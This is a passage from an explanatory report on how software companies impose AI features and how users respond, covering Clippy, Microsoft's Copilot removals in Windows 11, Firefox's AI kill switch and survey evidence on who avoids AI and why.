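The designers still have to test whether this works. They could give 20 bookkeepers a practice inbox in which the agent has misfiled one important email and drafted one reply with the wrong price, then count how many people notice each mistake and measure how long the job takes. If most people send the wrong price, bold type isn't enough, and the designers have to try something else. They may also find that some people receive almost nothing but newsletters and were happier with the single button. The company could offer them that button as an option and still keep the archive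 and the undo button.

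## Software that acts or appears unasked

The agent that sorts Marta's inbox does nothing until she presses its button. Many AI features, though, appear unrequested in programs people already use, or start working because the software has predicted what the user wants. When people complain that companies force AI on them, they may mean any of four practices, and a company that fixes the wrong one will keep getting complaints.

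### Four kinds of imposition

A company can leave people to start a tool themselves, switch it on by default, have it interrupt them while they are doing something else, or make it impossible to remove.

| Practice | Example | Cost to someone who doesn't want the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Offering | A phone has AI features that the owner has to turn on in the settings | Almost none |
| Switching on by default | A file storage service adds a floating AI button to everyone's screen | Finding the setting that turns it off |
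| Interrupting | A word processor offers help with a letter when someone types "Dear" | Attention, every time |
| Making it impossible to remove | A search engine puts AI summaries above its results and has no setting to turn them off | A little time or space, for as long as they use the product |

Apple first released the iPhone's AI features behind a switch that owners had to turn on, according to *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI* (Singh, 2026). Microsoft (2025) told administrators that a floating button in OneDrive, its file storage service, was on by default for eligible users, and that they had nothing to configure unless they wanted to disable it for someone. The button opens Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

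The problem in the last row can take more time than it seems to. Suppose Marta does 20 searches a day and spends 2 seconds scrolling past each unwanted summary, which adds up to about 4 hours a year. If she could turn the summaries off, she might spend 2 minutes finding the setting and not have to scroll past them again.

A product can combine these practices, and some are a matter of degree. ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* (2026) links to an earlier story about a test version of Windows 11 that let a company's administrators uninstall the Copilot app, but only if the employee hadn't used it for 28 days. One accidental click by the employee might therefore delay removal by four weeks.

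### When to act on a guess

Software that always waits for instructions never interrupts anyone, but it can't help people who don't know what to ask for. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), a paper from Microsoft, works out when software should act on a guess about what the user wants. Its example is LookOut, a program that read each email a person opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened their calendar and filled in the appointment.

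Under Horvitz's rule, software acts on its guess about a user's goal when acting has a higher expected value for her than doing nothing. The guess may be right or wrong, so each choice has two possible outcomes, each with some value to her. The expected value of a choice is the average of those two values, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

Only two differences between these values matter. The gain from acting rightly, b, is how much better off the user is when the software acts and she has the goal than when it does nothing. The loss from acting wrongly, a, is how much worse off she is when the software acts and she doesn't have the goal. Acting is worthwhile when the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss:

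p × b ≥ (1 − p) × a

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ a ÷ (a + b)

If a wrong guess sets the user back 1 unit and a right one gains her 0.6, the software should act only when it is at least 62.5 percent sure (1 ÷ 1.6). If designers make wrong guesses easier to dismiss, so that each sets her back only 0.3, the threshold falls to one third (0.3 ÷ 0.9), and the software can be wrong two times in three without leaving her worse off on average.

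The confidence threshold for acting should also be higher when the user is concentrating on another task, because an interruption is more disruptive then. It can be lower when the user is in a hurry, because they may gain more from help.

Software can also ask the user what she wants. A question usually bothers her less than an unwanted action, but helps a little less than a wanted one because she has to answer it. Suppose a question scores −0.2 when she doesn't have the goal and +0.5 when she does, while acting still scores −1 or +0.6. The software should then do nothing if the chance that she has the goal is below about 29 percent, ask if it is between 29 and 89 percent, and act without asking if it is higher.

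Horvitz designed LookOut to make its mistakes less disruptive. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. It waited longer before offering help with long emails, because they took longer to read. In one mode, an animated character asked the questions, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared if the user ignored it. Users could also set the thresholds for asking and acting.

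The threshold depends on whose gains the designers count. A company that wants more people to use its assistant may count every use as a benefit, whether or not it helps the user. If that raises b from 0.6 to 2 while a stays at 1, the threshold falls to 33 percent, as it did when designers made mistakes easier to dismiss, but each wrong guess still harms the user as much as before.

The test also applies to only one action at a time. Twenty features might each pass it but together interrupt someone all day, so a company needs somebody to count the interruptions across the whole product.

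### The Office Assistant

Microsoft released the best-known example of unwanted help, the Office Assistant, in Office 97, two years before Horvitz published his rule. The assistant was an animated character, by default a paperclip named Clippit, which people soon called Clippy.

The designers were trying to solve a real problem. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that the programs had gained so many commands that customers often wrote to request features they already had. In most offices, people who got stuck asked the one colleague who had mastered the software. Sinofsky's team wanted Office to provide that help itself.

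#### The Lumière research

Researchers at Microsoft began a project called Lumière in 1993 to infer software users' needs from their actions. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes how they first tested whether human experts could do this. People with different levels of skill worked on tasks in the spreadsheet program Excel, believing an experimental help system was watching them. An expert in another room was actually watching their screens and typing the advice.

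The experts could often work out what people were trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice did a lot of harm. People took the advice seriously even though they knew the system was experimental. They started trying the features it mentioned, which made the expert think the guess had been right and give more like it. With practice, the experts gave less advice and phrased it conditionally, as "if you are trying to do x, then...".

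The researchers then built a prototype for Excel that covered about 40 problems. It used signs of trouble, such as searching through several menus, undoing an action or pausing suddenly, to calculate the probability that the person wanted help. If this passed a threshold, a small window appeared with a suggestion. A wrong guess caused little disruption, because the window didn't interrupt typing, and if the person ignored it, it showed an apology and closed. Users could also change the threshold by moving a slider, which Horvitz calls a "volume control" in *Lumiere Project*, towards "bother me less" or "bother me more".

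#### What Microsoft left out

Office 97 went on sale in January 1997 with a much simpler system, for which the Lumière researchers had provided part of the technology.

| | Lumière prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| Record of the user's skills | Kept and updated | None |
| Actions it considered | Patterns over time | A few simple, recent actions |
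| Typed questions | Combined with the user's actions | Analysed separately |
| Unrequested help | When the probability passed the user's threshold | When a simple rule applied |

The Office Assistant, known as Clippy, used the researchers' probability calculations only when someone asked it for help. A separate set of simple rules decided when the character appeared with a tip. Horvitz recalls that when the researchers heard about this, they worried it would distract people. Clippy's reputation as a failure of early artificial intelligence is thus partly undeserved, since the interruptions came from the simple rules rather than the probability calculations.

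Sinofsky disagrees about how much the missing technology would have helped. He thinks the programs had too many commands for the methods of the time to choose well between them. It hurt him when the researcher behind the technology later told *The Economist* that Office hadn't used enough of it. In his view, the decisive mistake was the rule for offering help with letters. When someone began a new Word document with "Dear" and a name, then pressed return, the Assistant remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter. If they accepted its help, they got a complicated series of screens with options that few of them needed.

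The letter rule shows that a correct guess can still be a bad reason to act. Someone who types "Dear Mr Jones" is almost certainly writing a letter, but Horvitz's formula uses the probability that they want help with it, and most people who have got that far don't. Even those who might accept help would gain little from a difficult set of options. If helping someone who wants it has a benefit of 0.05 and interrupting someone who doesn't has a harm of 1, the software should be more than 95 percent sure that the person wants help before it acts.

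The gain also shrinks as people learn, so a tip that is useful the first time may be worthless the tenth. An assistant without a record of what someone can do has no good basis for deciding when to stop. The researchers' complaint about this seems right, because even simply counting how often each person had refused help would have made the letter rule less annoying.

Sinofsky calls the team's usability research on the character the most intensive that Office had done on any feature. The team repeated the tests in Japan and Europe to see if reactions differed, and varied the character's size, noise, movement and how often it appeared. One likely reason the tests didn't prevent the failure is that people can find an animated paperclip charming in a short session but maddening after a month. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, had long ridiculed the idea and called the character a clown.

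#### Complaints and removal

Some early critics objected more to being monitored than to being interrupted. Salon (May 1997) called the Assistant a step in an Orwellian direction because it tried to anticipate people's needs by monitoring what they did. Horvitz told the magazine that the product was much less intelligent than its publicity suggested.

Others disliked the paperclip's manner. One user quoted in *Microsoft Gives Clippy the Ax* (Dyck, 2001) found it "condescending and pedantic". It was also hard to ignore, because the Office team had it deliver ordinary messages, such as asking whether to save a file. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* describes Stanford student Luke Swartz's thesis on why people hated it. Swartz interviewed Word users, ran an experiment with different characters, and concluded that the paperclip was "almost a textbook case of what not to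 do".

Microsoft used the complaints to sell the next version of Office. Office XP, released in 2001, had the Assistant turned off by default, and Microsoft promoted this on a website mocking Clippy that received about 22 million page views, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft turns 35*. People could still turn the Assistant on, although Dyck wrote that Office XP would not include it. Microsoft removed the Assistant in Office 2007.

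A columnist for Microsoft's own developer magazine thought the anger was out of proportion because people could turn Clippy off, so the dispute was only about "the default state of a single checkbox" (MSDN, 2011). But that default applied to millions of people who had never opened the options menu, many of them the inexperienced users the Assistant was meant to help. Those who did know about the setting had already put up with the interruptions that sent them looking for it. The column is still a fair reply to anyone who remembers Clippy as impossible to remove.

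### Copilot in Windows 11

Microsoft began removing Copilot buttons 25 years after it stopped turning Clippy on by default. By March 2026, Copilot had been spreading through Windows 11 for more than 18 months, according to ITPro. Microsoft had added an "Ask Copilot" button to Photos and the Snipping Tool, which takes screenshots, and a Copilot icon to Notepad, a plain text editor that people had long valued for its simplicity. It had also added Copilot commands to the right-click menu for files stored in OneDrive.

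The complaints grew in November 2025, when Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote on X that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", meaning an operating system built around AI agents. Many people replied that they wanted it to be faster and more reliable instead. In January 2026, with Windows 11 past a billion users, Davuluri began to talk about fixing Windows 11's "pain points", as TWiT (2026) recounts. Soon afterwards, ITPro noted reports that Microsoft had shelved plans for further AI features in the settings app and in File Explorer, the program for finding and organising files.

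On 20 March, in *Our commitment to Windows quality* (Microsoft, 2026), Davuluri promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", meaning buttons and menu items that open Copilot. The reductions would start with the Snipping Tool, Photos, Notepad and Widgets (a panel of news and weather). It was one item in a long list, and most of the others had nothing to do with AI.

| What people wanted | What Microsoft offered testers | When testing began, in 2026 |
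|---|---|---|
| A movable taskbar | The option to put the bar of open programs at the top or side of the screen | May |
| Fewer disruptions from updates | Longer pauses, a single monthly restart, and the choice to shut down without installing an update | April |
| A faster File Explorer | Quicker opening, smoother navigation and fewer hangs | By 1 May |
| Quieter widgets | Fewer alerts and calmer default settings | May |
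| Clearer search | A calmer home screen, and web results without promotional content | July |

These requests resemble the frustrations that ordinary computer users reported to Hertzum and Hornbæk. About half of those frustrations came from slow or failing software. Some of the requests were also to restore options that Microsoft had removed, such as moving the taskbar, which people could do in Windows 10 but not in Windows 11 when it was released in 2021.

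By 1 May, Microsoft had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from the Snipping Tool and Photos, according to *Windows quality update* (Microsoft, 2026). In Notepad, the company only replaced the Copilot icon with the label "Writing Tools". The new label makes the feature's purpose clearer, as the design guidelines for AI products recommend, but it does little for someone who wanted a plain text editor.

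Davuluri reported on the other promises on 31 July in *Windows quality* (Microsoft, 2026). Most of the changes had reached only Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test new versions, and would start to reach other people in the autumn. Davuluri also added four areas of work, including faster setup for new computers and lower memory use.

In August, Microsoft withdrew a Copilot version of the taskbar's search box that it had offered to a small group of testers, most of them business customers. It said it was removing the box temporarily to "incorporate your feedback". Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* noted that Microsoft didn't explain what the feedback was. The company was also merging its separate Copilot apps for consumers and businesses, which gave it another reason to withdraw the box.

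Microsoft announced more removals in the autumn. One was a Copilot shortcut in the chat list of Teams, its workplace messaging program, which opened a reduced version of the assistant (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft will remove the Copilot shortcut from the Teams chat list*). In October it said it would remove eight AI commands from File Explorer (Claessens, 2026, *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11*), including the right-click commands for summarising and comparing OneDrive files (TechRadar, *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features*). People could still use the same functions elsewhere.

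#### Dislike or tidying up

Microsoft was reducing the number of places where Copilot appeared, but in September it presented a single, more capable version as the centre of its long-term AI strategy, according to *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026). That month, *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* (Giret, 2026) reported that the company had stopped using Copilot's name to market its newest computers. Yet paying Copilot customers would automatically get an updated Copilot button in OneDrive on the web, according to Microsoft's *Improved capabilities for files with Copilot in OneDrive Web*.

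The spring removals look like a response to dislike, since they followed months of public complaints and Davuluri's letter presented them as an answer to feedback. THE Journal's *Microsoft Scales Back Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* inferred that the company thought pushing Copilot into everyday tasks was doing more harm than good. The later removals are weaker evidence, because a company merging several versions of a product would remove some old buttons anyway.

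Low use could also explain all of them. If hardly anyone clicked "Ask Copilot" in the Snipping Tool, Microsoft would have had reason to remove the button even if nobody had complained. Its posts include no usage figures for the buttons, so outsiders can't tell how much the complaints mattered.

The people Microsoft listened to weren't typical users, either. Davuluri addressed the letter to Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows, and met a group of them in Seattle the night before publishing it. They care much more about Windows than Marta does. She may have been just as annoyed by the buttons, or may never have noticed them.

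### Firefox's switch for blocking AI

Firefox provides better evidence of how many people object to AI features strongly enough to act, because its maker, Mozilla, added a single switch to turn those features off, and Mozilla's chief executive later discussed how many people had used it. When Mozilla asked its online community in late 2025 about adding an AI panel to the browser, the replies were overwhelmingly negative. People protested again when Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive and talked about his plans for AI. He told the news site CNET that Mozilla had already planned a way to turn AI off but brought it forward because of the reaction.

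Mozilla announced the controls on 2 February 2026 in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (Mozilla, 2026) and released them on 24 February with Firefox 148. In the desktop browser's settings, people can separately turn off five features: translation, descriptions of images in PDF files, suggested groups of tabs, previews of links, and a chatbot in the sidebar. Another switch blocks all of them, along with any generative AI features Mozilla adds later, and stops the browser from advertising them. The choice stays in place when Firefox updates.

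By June, 1 percent of Firefox users had turned on the browser's AI kill switch and another 3 percent had turned off some AI features, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. The article concludes that people wanted the option but did not want to use it, and suggests that most of those who asked for the switch either didn't follow through or found some of the features useful.

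The figures don't support that conclusion. Firefox has about 200 million monthly users, so 1 percent could be up to 2 million people, or fewer if the percentage covers only desktop users. That is still far more people than could have argued about AI on Mozilla's forums. Every protester may have used the switch, and most of the people who didn't use it may never have asked for it.

#### Why so few people used it

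The simplest reading is that the protesters were a small, vocal group. The technology writer Anil Dash predicted this three months before Mozilla released the controls, in *I know you don’t want them to want AI, but…* (Dash, 2025). Dash accepted that people had good reasons to hate the big AI companies, including their effects on workers and their use of other people's writing and pictures. But he pointed out that hundreds of millions of people choose to use AI tools, and he thought many of Firefox's most committed users were in denial about their friends and families using them.

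Dash still wanted Mozilla to provide a button to shut off all AI features. He argued that only "a tiny percentage" of people wanted one, but they would never stop complaining without it, and the arguments took energy away from better uses. Once it had the button, Mozilla could work on protecting the privacy of people who did use AI, much as Firefox had once protected people from pop-up ads. Dash admitted that every extra setting is expensive to maintain over the life of a product. His argument holds even if almost nobody uses the button, since people who want AI lose nothing by having it there.

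Another explanation is that people seldom change default settings. In 2011 the usability researcher Jared Spool described a study of several hundred people's Microsoft Word settings files, in which fewer than 5 percent had changed anything. By that standard, 4 percent of users turning off AI features within four months is quite a lot. Similarly, few Firefox users have signed up for its new built-in VPN, a free service that hides people's browsing from their internet provider, but that doesn't mean the rest dislike privacy. About 1.5 million people signed up in roughly the first month, which is less than 1 percent of Firefox's users, although Mozilla may not have offered it to all of them.

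People choose differently when software asks them than when they have to find a setting themselves. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused, though only a minority had turned on an older setting that limited tracking. Many Firefox users might likewise block AI if the browser asked them.

Some users probably didn't know about the switch, which is on a settings page that people who don't read technology news had little reason to visit. They are easy to confuse with users who knew about it but kept the default, because both groups left the setting unchanged. Telling people about the switch would help only those who didn't know.

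The strongest objectors may also have left Firefox before the switch existed, in which case Mozilla's percentages would not include them. Several browsers use Firefox's code without its AI features, and someone angry enough to argue with Mozilla for weeks could easily install one. This probably explains only a small part of the result, because changing browsers takes more effort than changing a setting, and the people who left would make much difference only if they outnumbered those who stayed and used the switch.

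Finally, people may like some of the features. Three times as many users turned off only some of the AI features as blocked all of them, so most of those who used the controls wanted to keep something. They most likely wanted to keep translation, which some people may not think of as AI. Others may not mind features they never notice. A chatbot in a sidebar barely bothers someone who never opens the sidebar, so in Horvitz's terms, *a* is close to zero.

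The low percentage therefore shows that few Firefox users disliked the AI features enough to look for a way to remove them, but not how many would prefer a browser without them. Dash's explanation and users' tendency to keep default settings seem to matter most, but we can't tell from the published figures how much each contributes.

#### Data that would decide

Mozilla could learn much more from an experiment that randomly divided users who had never opened the AI settings into three groups. One would see nothing new, another would see a short notice about the switch, and the third would have to choose whether to keep or block AI features before continuing. Mozilla would also need to record how often people in each group used the features.

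| Explanation | Result to expect if it is mostly right |
|---|---|
| A small, vocal group | Few people block AI, even when they have to choose |
| The pull of defaults | The notice has little effect, but many block AI when they have to choose |
| Ignorance of the switch | Many people block AI after seeing the notice |
| Objectors had already left | More people stopped using Firefox where Mozilla introduced AI features earlier |
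| People like the features | Few people block AI when they have to choose, and most use some of the features regularly |

The row about people leaving requires older data, which Mozilla may have if it introduced the features gradually. The comparison would be most reliable if Mozilla chose at random which users got them first.

Even this experiment could mislead, because it would make people who had never thought about the matter choose an answer, and the wording could influence them, as it does in polls. Mozilla could ask again a few months later to see how many had changed their minds. It could also survey a sample of users about AI and, with their permission, compare their answers with their settings. If many people said they wanted no AI in their browser but had left it on, settings would be a poor measure of dislike.

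### Products sold as free of AI

Some people choose another product instead of looking for a setting that turns AI off. Singh argues that having no AI is becoming a selling point, as having no advertisements once was. When a user wanted search results without AI, Google Search suggested DuckDuckGo, a rival that lets people turn its AI features off. The note-taking app Obsidian has no AI built in, though people can add it with plug-ins. Proton, a company known for private email, makes a chatbot but doesn't give it access to people's messages by default.

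Most of these companies offer a choice about AI more than they offer software without it. Firefox, DuckDuckGo and Proton all have AI features, and Obsidian's users can install them. Their popularity is therefore consistent with people wanting unobtrusive AI. Some customers may also have chosen these products for privacy and not care about AI either way.

Android Authority, which published Singh's article, asked readers what mattered more. Sixty-four percent chose fewer AI features, 26 percent chose better controls over AI, and 2 percent chose more AI features. But only 104 people voted, and they had chosen to open an article about avoiding AI. At most, the result suggests that many people who complain about AI features would accept better controls instead of fewer features.

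The comparison with advertisements is also weak because advertisements fund a free service, while AI features cost a company money to run. A company that removes advertisements has to replace that income, usually with subscriptions. A version without AI features should be cheaper to provide, so customers have less reason to accept paying more for it.

Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions for households and raised the price. Australia's consumer regulator sued it in 2025, alleging that it had misled subscribers by not telling them about a "Classic" plan, which left out Copilot and kept the old price. According to the regulator, subscribers could find this plan only by starting to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to those who switched to it. The number of people who chose the Classic plan once they knew about it would be better evidence of demand for software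 without AI than any reader poll, although it would also include people who liked Copilot but didn't think it was worth the extra money.

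## Whether dislike slows adoption

Someone who turns off every AI feature in Firefox may still use a chatbot several times a day, so browser settings can't show how many people dislike AI enough to go without it. The number of people who never use AI is better evidence, though they may have reasons other than dislike.

### Why non-users stay away

In February 2026 about half of US adults said they never used chatbots. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how these people rated five possible reasons.

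| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 11% |

The most common major reason, lack of interest, is also the hardest to interpret. Some people who gave it may have no use for a chatbot and nothing against it. We would expect many such people based on research on the technology acceptance model, in which usefulness is the strongest predictor of use. But Pew's list didn't include objections to AI's effects on jobs, schools or the environment, or to the power of the companies behind it. People who refuse to use chatbots on principle could only say that they weren't interested, so the 60 percent probably includes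 some who strongly object to AI.

Concerns about privacy and accuracy are clearer cases of dislike, but many users share them. In the same survey, 71 percent of adults thought more use of AI would make their personal information less secure. Even if that included every non-user, it would also have to include at least 20 percent of adults who use chatbots, or about two in five users. The same worry may deter one person but not another who gets something in return for using them.

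Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40 percent who said they were not at all likely to. Only 5 percent thought it very or extremely likely. Those who thought it unlikely make up about a third of all adults. Some of them will probably use one anyway, since people often mispredict their own behaviour, but they don't seem to be waiting for a better product.

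#### Refusing AI and never getting round to it

A Census Bureau survey separated people who had decided against using AI from people who just hadn't used it. Ford and Ford (2026) analysed the answers of 7,209 adults in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a paper for the Phoenix Center, an American think tank. Fifty-seven percent said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. Among the non-users who gave a yes or no answer, 32 percent had opted out of AI.

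That percentage excludes more than a fifth of the non-users, many of whom weren't sure whether they had opted out. If none of the excluded people had opted out, the share would fall to about a quarter of non-users, or roughly one adult in ten. "Opted out" could also mean anything from deciding never to use AI to switching off an AI summary once.

AI use fell with age, from 69 percent of adults under 30 to 37 percent of those aged 70 and over, and rose with education, from 42 percent of people who hadn't been to college to 80 percent of people with a graduate degree. But among non-users, Ford and Ford found that opting out had little to do with age or income. Women were more likely than men to have opted out, and members of ethnic minorities were less likely than white people. If about a quarter of the non-users in every age group have refused AI, then refusal can explain only about a quarter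 of the difference in use between young and old, and the rest comes from people who never decided against it.

NORC's November 2025 survey implies that about 55 percent of pessimists use AI, against 71 percent of everyone else. If pessimists used AI at the same rate as other people, about 71 percent of adults would have been using it instead of 62. This calculation assumes that pessimism causes the whole difference, which overstates its effect if some people are pessimistic because they have never tried AI. It may also miss part of the effect, since young adults are both more pessimistic about AI and more eager to use it than other people. Nine points is therefore a rough guess at the order of magnitude, and it would mean that dislike reduces adoption but isn't the main reason people don't use AI.

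### Whether opinions come before use

Surveying the same people repeatedly can reveal more about cause and effect than a single poll. *Beyond Acceptance* (Oksanen, Vepsäläinen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people in six European countries and followed a group in Finland over time. Across the six countries, people were more likely to use generative AI if they had a positive attitude to AI, had already used other smart technology, and saw themselves as users of new technology. In Finland, changes in people's attitudes were associated with increases in their use.

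The Finnish result is some of the most direct evidence that opinion affects adoption, but it could also arise because using AI improves people's opinion of it. Someone who starts using a chatbot between surveys and likes it will report both more use and a better opinion in the second survey. Laboratory sessions with ChatGPT can make people more accepting of AI. A clearer test would record the opinions of people who had never used AI and check a year later which of them had started.

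Some studies compare attitudes over time without following the same people. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) used British surveys from 2023 and 2024 to examine whether worry about AI's risks to society helps explain why fewer women use it. The surveys questioned different people each year, so the researchers paired respondents of similar age, education and other characteristics. Pairing helps, but it provides weaker evidence than following the same women as their views of AI change.

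Research on intentions gives attitudes a larger role than the older work on office software did. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted whether people intended to use AI. Usefulness affected acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. Venkatesh and colleagues had concluded almost the reverse, that attitude added nothing once they accounted for usefulness and ease. Both findings could hold for the same people, if they like tools that help them and plan to use the tools they like. If Samaniego Cho and colleagues are right, a company could improve a useful tool's chances by making people trust it more, although their results concern intention to use AI rather than actual use.

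The largest of these studies, *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), surveyed a panel of 12,224 US residents in two rounds, a year apart. Men, younger adults, people with higher incomes and people with college degrees were more likely to use language models. The gaps weren't shrinking, and in many cases they seemed to be growing. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, we might expect the groups that started late to be catching up by now.

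Democratic-leaning respondents were also more likely to use language models, although Pew found in June 2026 that more Democrats than Republicans were mainly concerned about AI. Angrisani and colleagues link the gaps in use partly to income, occupation and digital skills, and partly to traits such as openness to new experiences, which may matter more to whether someone tries a chatbot than their opinion of how AI will affect the country.

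#### Changing beliefs without changing use

In *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) tested in Denmark whether changing what people thought of ChatGPT made them use it more. About 18,000 workers in 11 occupations, from accountants to teachers, completed a survey between November 2023 and January 2024. They judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time taken by each of six tasks from their occupation. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group how experts had rated the same tasks, with a short explanation of each rating.

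The information moved workers' estimates about 15 percent closer to the experts', and much of the change remained two weeks later. But the workers who had seen it were no more likely to have used ChatGPT in those two weeks.

This is weaker evidence against the power of beliefs than it sounds. A change of 15 percent is small, and workers' beliefs were only loosely related to their intentions in the first place. The experiment's effect on intended use was slightly smaller than the one Humlum and Vestergaard calculated from this loose relation, but statistically compatible with it. Two weeks is also a short time to change how one works. The study does give reason to doubt that a leaflet about ChatGPT's abilities will do much. Fifty-five percent of participants signed up for an information sheet on using ChatGPT in their jobs, but only 18 percent eventually clicked on it.

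ChatGPT's free version was much weaker then than it is now, so the workers' estimates of its usefulness are out of date. Their reasons for not using a tool they considered useful may be less dated. Among workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took them, between 50 and 60 percent didn't intend to use it for that task. Forty-three percent said they needed training, and 35 percent said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 10 percent mentioned a fear of being replaced or becoming dependent on technology.

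### Labels, knowledge and reputation

Three recent sets of experiments isolate particular kinds of dislike. One concerns the word "AI", another how much people know about the technology, and the third what colleagues think of people who use it.

In 2024 Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu tested whether mentioning AI makes people less willing to buy a product. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the term "artificial intelligence". People who saw the term reported a lower intention to buy. The researchers surveyed more than 1,000 US adults in total and found the same effect for other products and services. The effect was stronger for risky purchases, such as medical devices and financial services. The researchers attributed the lower intention to buy to lower emotional trust, meaning that people felt less comfortable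 relying on the product.

The word "AI" therefore seems to put some buyers off, just as Queneau's name made some readers prefer his version of a story. But nobody in the experiments spent any money, and in a real shop a buyer may find the AI label on every television. The result is also weak evidence about chatbots, because people open a chatbot to use AI, while a television is useful without it and its buyer can treat AI as an unwanted extra.

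People who know less about AI are typically more receptive to using it, according to a 2025 paper by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel. They measured people's knowledge of AI with test questions and asked how willing they were to use it. The pattern appeared in comparisons between countries and in six further studies. They also found that people expect the opposite.

The less knowledgeable participants didn't think AI was more capable or ethical than others did, and they feared it no less. Tully and colleagues attributed their interest to a sense of magic, because a program that writes poems is more amazing if you don't know how it does it. The effect was strongest for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as giving emotional support. For more mechanical tasks, such as analysing test results, the better informed were more receptive.

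Angrisani and colleagues' survey seems to show the opposite, because people with better internet skills and higher scores on cognitive tests were more likely to use language models. Both findings can be true, since being receptive to a tool doesn't give someone the skill to use it or a job in which it helps. An engineer who finds nothing magical about a chatbot may use it all day. The ordinary users most impressed by AI may therefore use it least, so teaching the public about AI may not win people over. Teaching people to use AI for particular tasks might be more effective than explaining how it works.

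#### The social penalty

People may also avoid AI, or hide their use of it, because others disapprove. In 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll tested this in four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. In the first, people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell their manager about it.

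The second experiment showed that their fear was justified. Participants read about employees who got help from AI, from another source or from nobody, and rated those helped by AI as lazier, less competent and less independent. In the third, participants acted as managers choosing a job candidate. Those who rarely used AI themselves tended to pass over candidates who used it regularly, while frequent users preferred them. In the last experiment, the penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task.

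All four experiments concern people described in a few lines. A real manager knows whether the report was good, and may not care how Marta wrote her letters as long as the customers pay. Frequent users' preference also implies the penalty will fade as more managers use AI.

Fear of judgment seems to be a minor obstacle for non-users. Only 3 percent of them told Pew it was a major reason for not using chatbots, though people may be reluctant to admit that they care what others think. Such judgment probably affects whether people talk about using AI more than whether they use it. If so, surveys would miss some use, and employees who hide their use of a tool couldn't teach it to each other.

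### Use at work

Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16 percent used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026). A quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The business figure counts small and large firms equally, and employees may use chatbots that their firm hasn't adopted.

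Because employers can require or forbid AI tools, use doesn't always reflect what workers think of them. Marta uses an invoice reader she finds clumsy because she has to. Many of the Danish workers thought a tool would save them time but didn't use it, partly because they weren't allowed to. Restrictions particularly affected occupations that handle sensitive information, such as financial advisers and lawyers. A low rate of use among lawyers may therefore reflect their firms' rules more than their opinions.

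Worry about one's job doesn't seem to prevent use either. In the Census Bureau's household survey, 24 percent of AI users said they were worried about its impact on their careers. Ford and Ford found this worry concentrated among educated people and those who worked from home. About 80 percent or more of the most qualified people use AI, as do about 80 percent or more of those who worked from home. Some worried people may use AI to avoid falling behind. However, the survey included this question only for users, so it doesn't measure how many non-users avoid AI out of the same fear.

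Companies that sell workplace software publish alarming surveys of "resistance" to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Most of you are rejecting AI*, reports on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, whose business is helping firms get employees to use their software. In the past 30 days, 54 percent of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work manually, and another 33 percent hadn't used AI at all. The article describes these two groups together as "roughly eight in 10" workers avoiding or rejecting the technology, although the figures add up to 87 percent.

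Neither group is necessarily rejecting AI. Suppose Marta uses her company's AI tool to read 800 invoices in a month and types in one handwritten invoice herself. She has bypassed the tool, but she was right to if it can't read handwriting. Some of the 33 percent may work for firms that offer them no AI. To measure resistance, a survey would have to ask how often people had a suitable tool available, how often they used it, and why they didn't the other times.

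When people are required to use an AI tool, disliking it may affect how well they use it more than whether they use it. An employee can open the assistant once a day only to satisfy her manager, or accept its output without reading it. A usage count would record both as adoption.

### Errands for an AI agent

Almost nobody is handing everyday errands to AI agents yet, judging by figures that three companies that would carry out those errands gave investors in autumn 2026. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) collects the figures.

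| Company | Orders through outside AI agents | Normal volume |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | 4 rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween | 320 million rides and deliveries that week |
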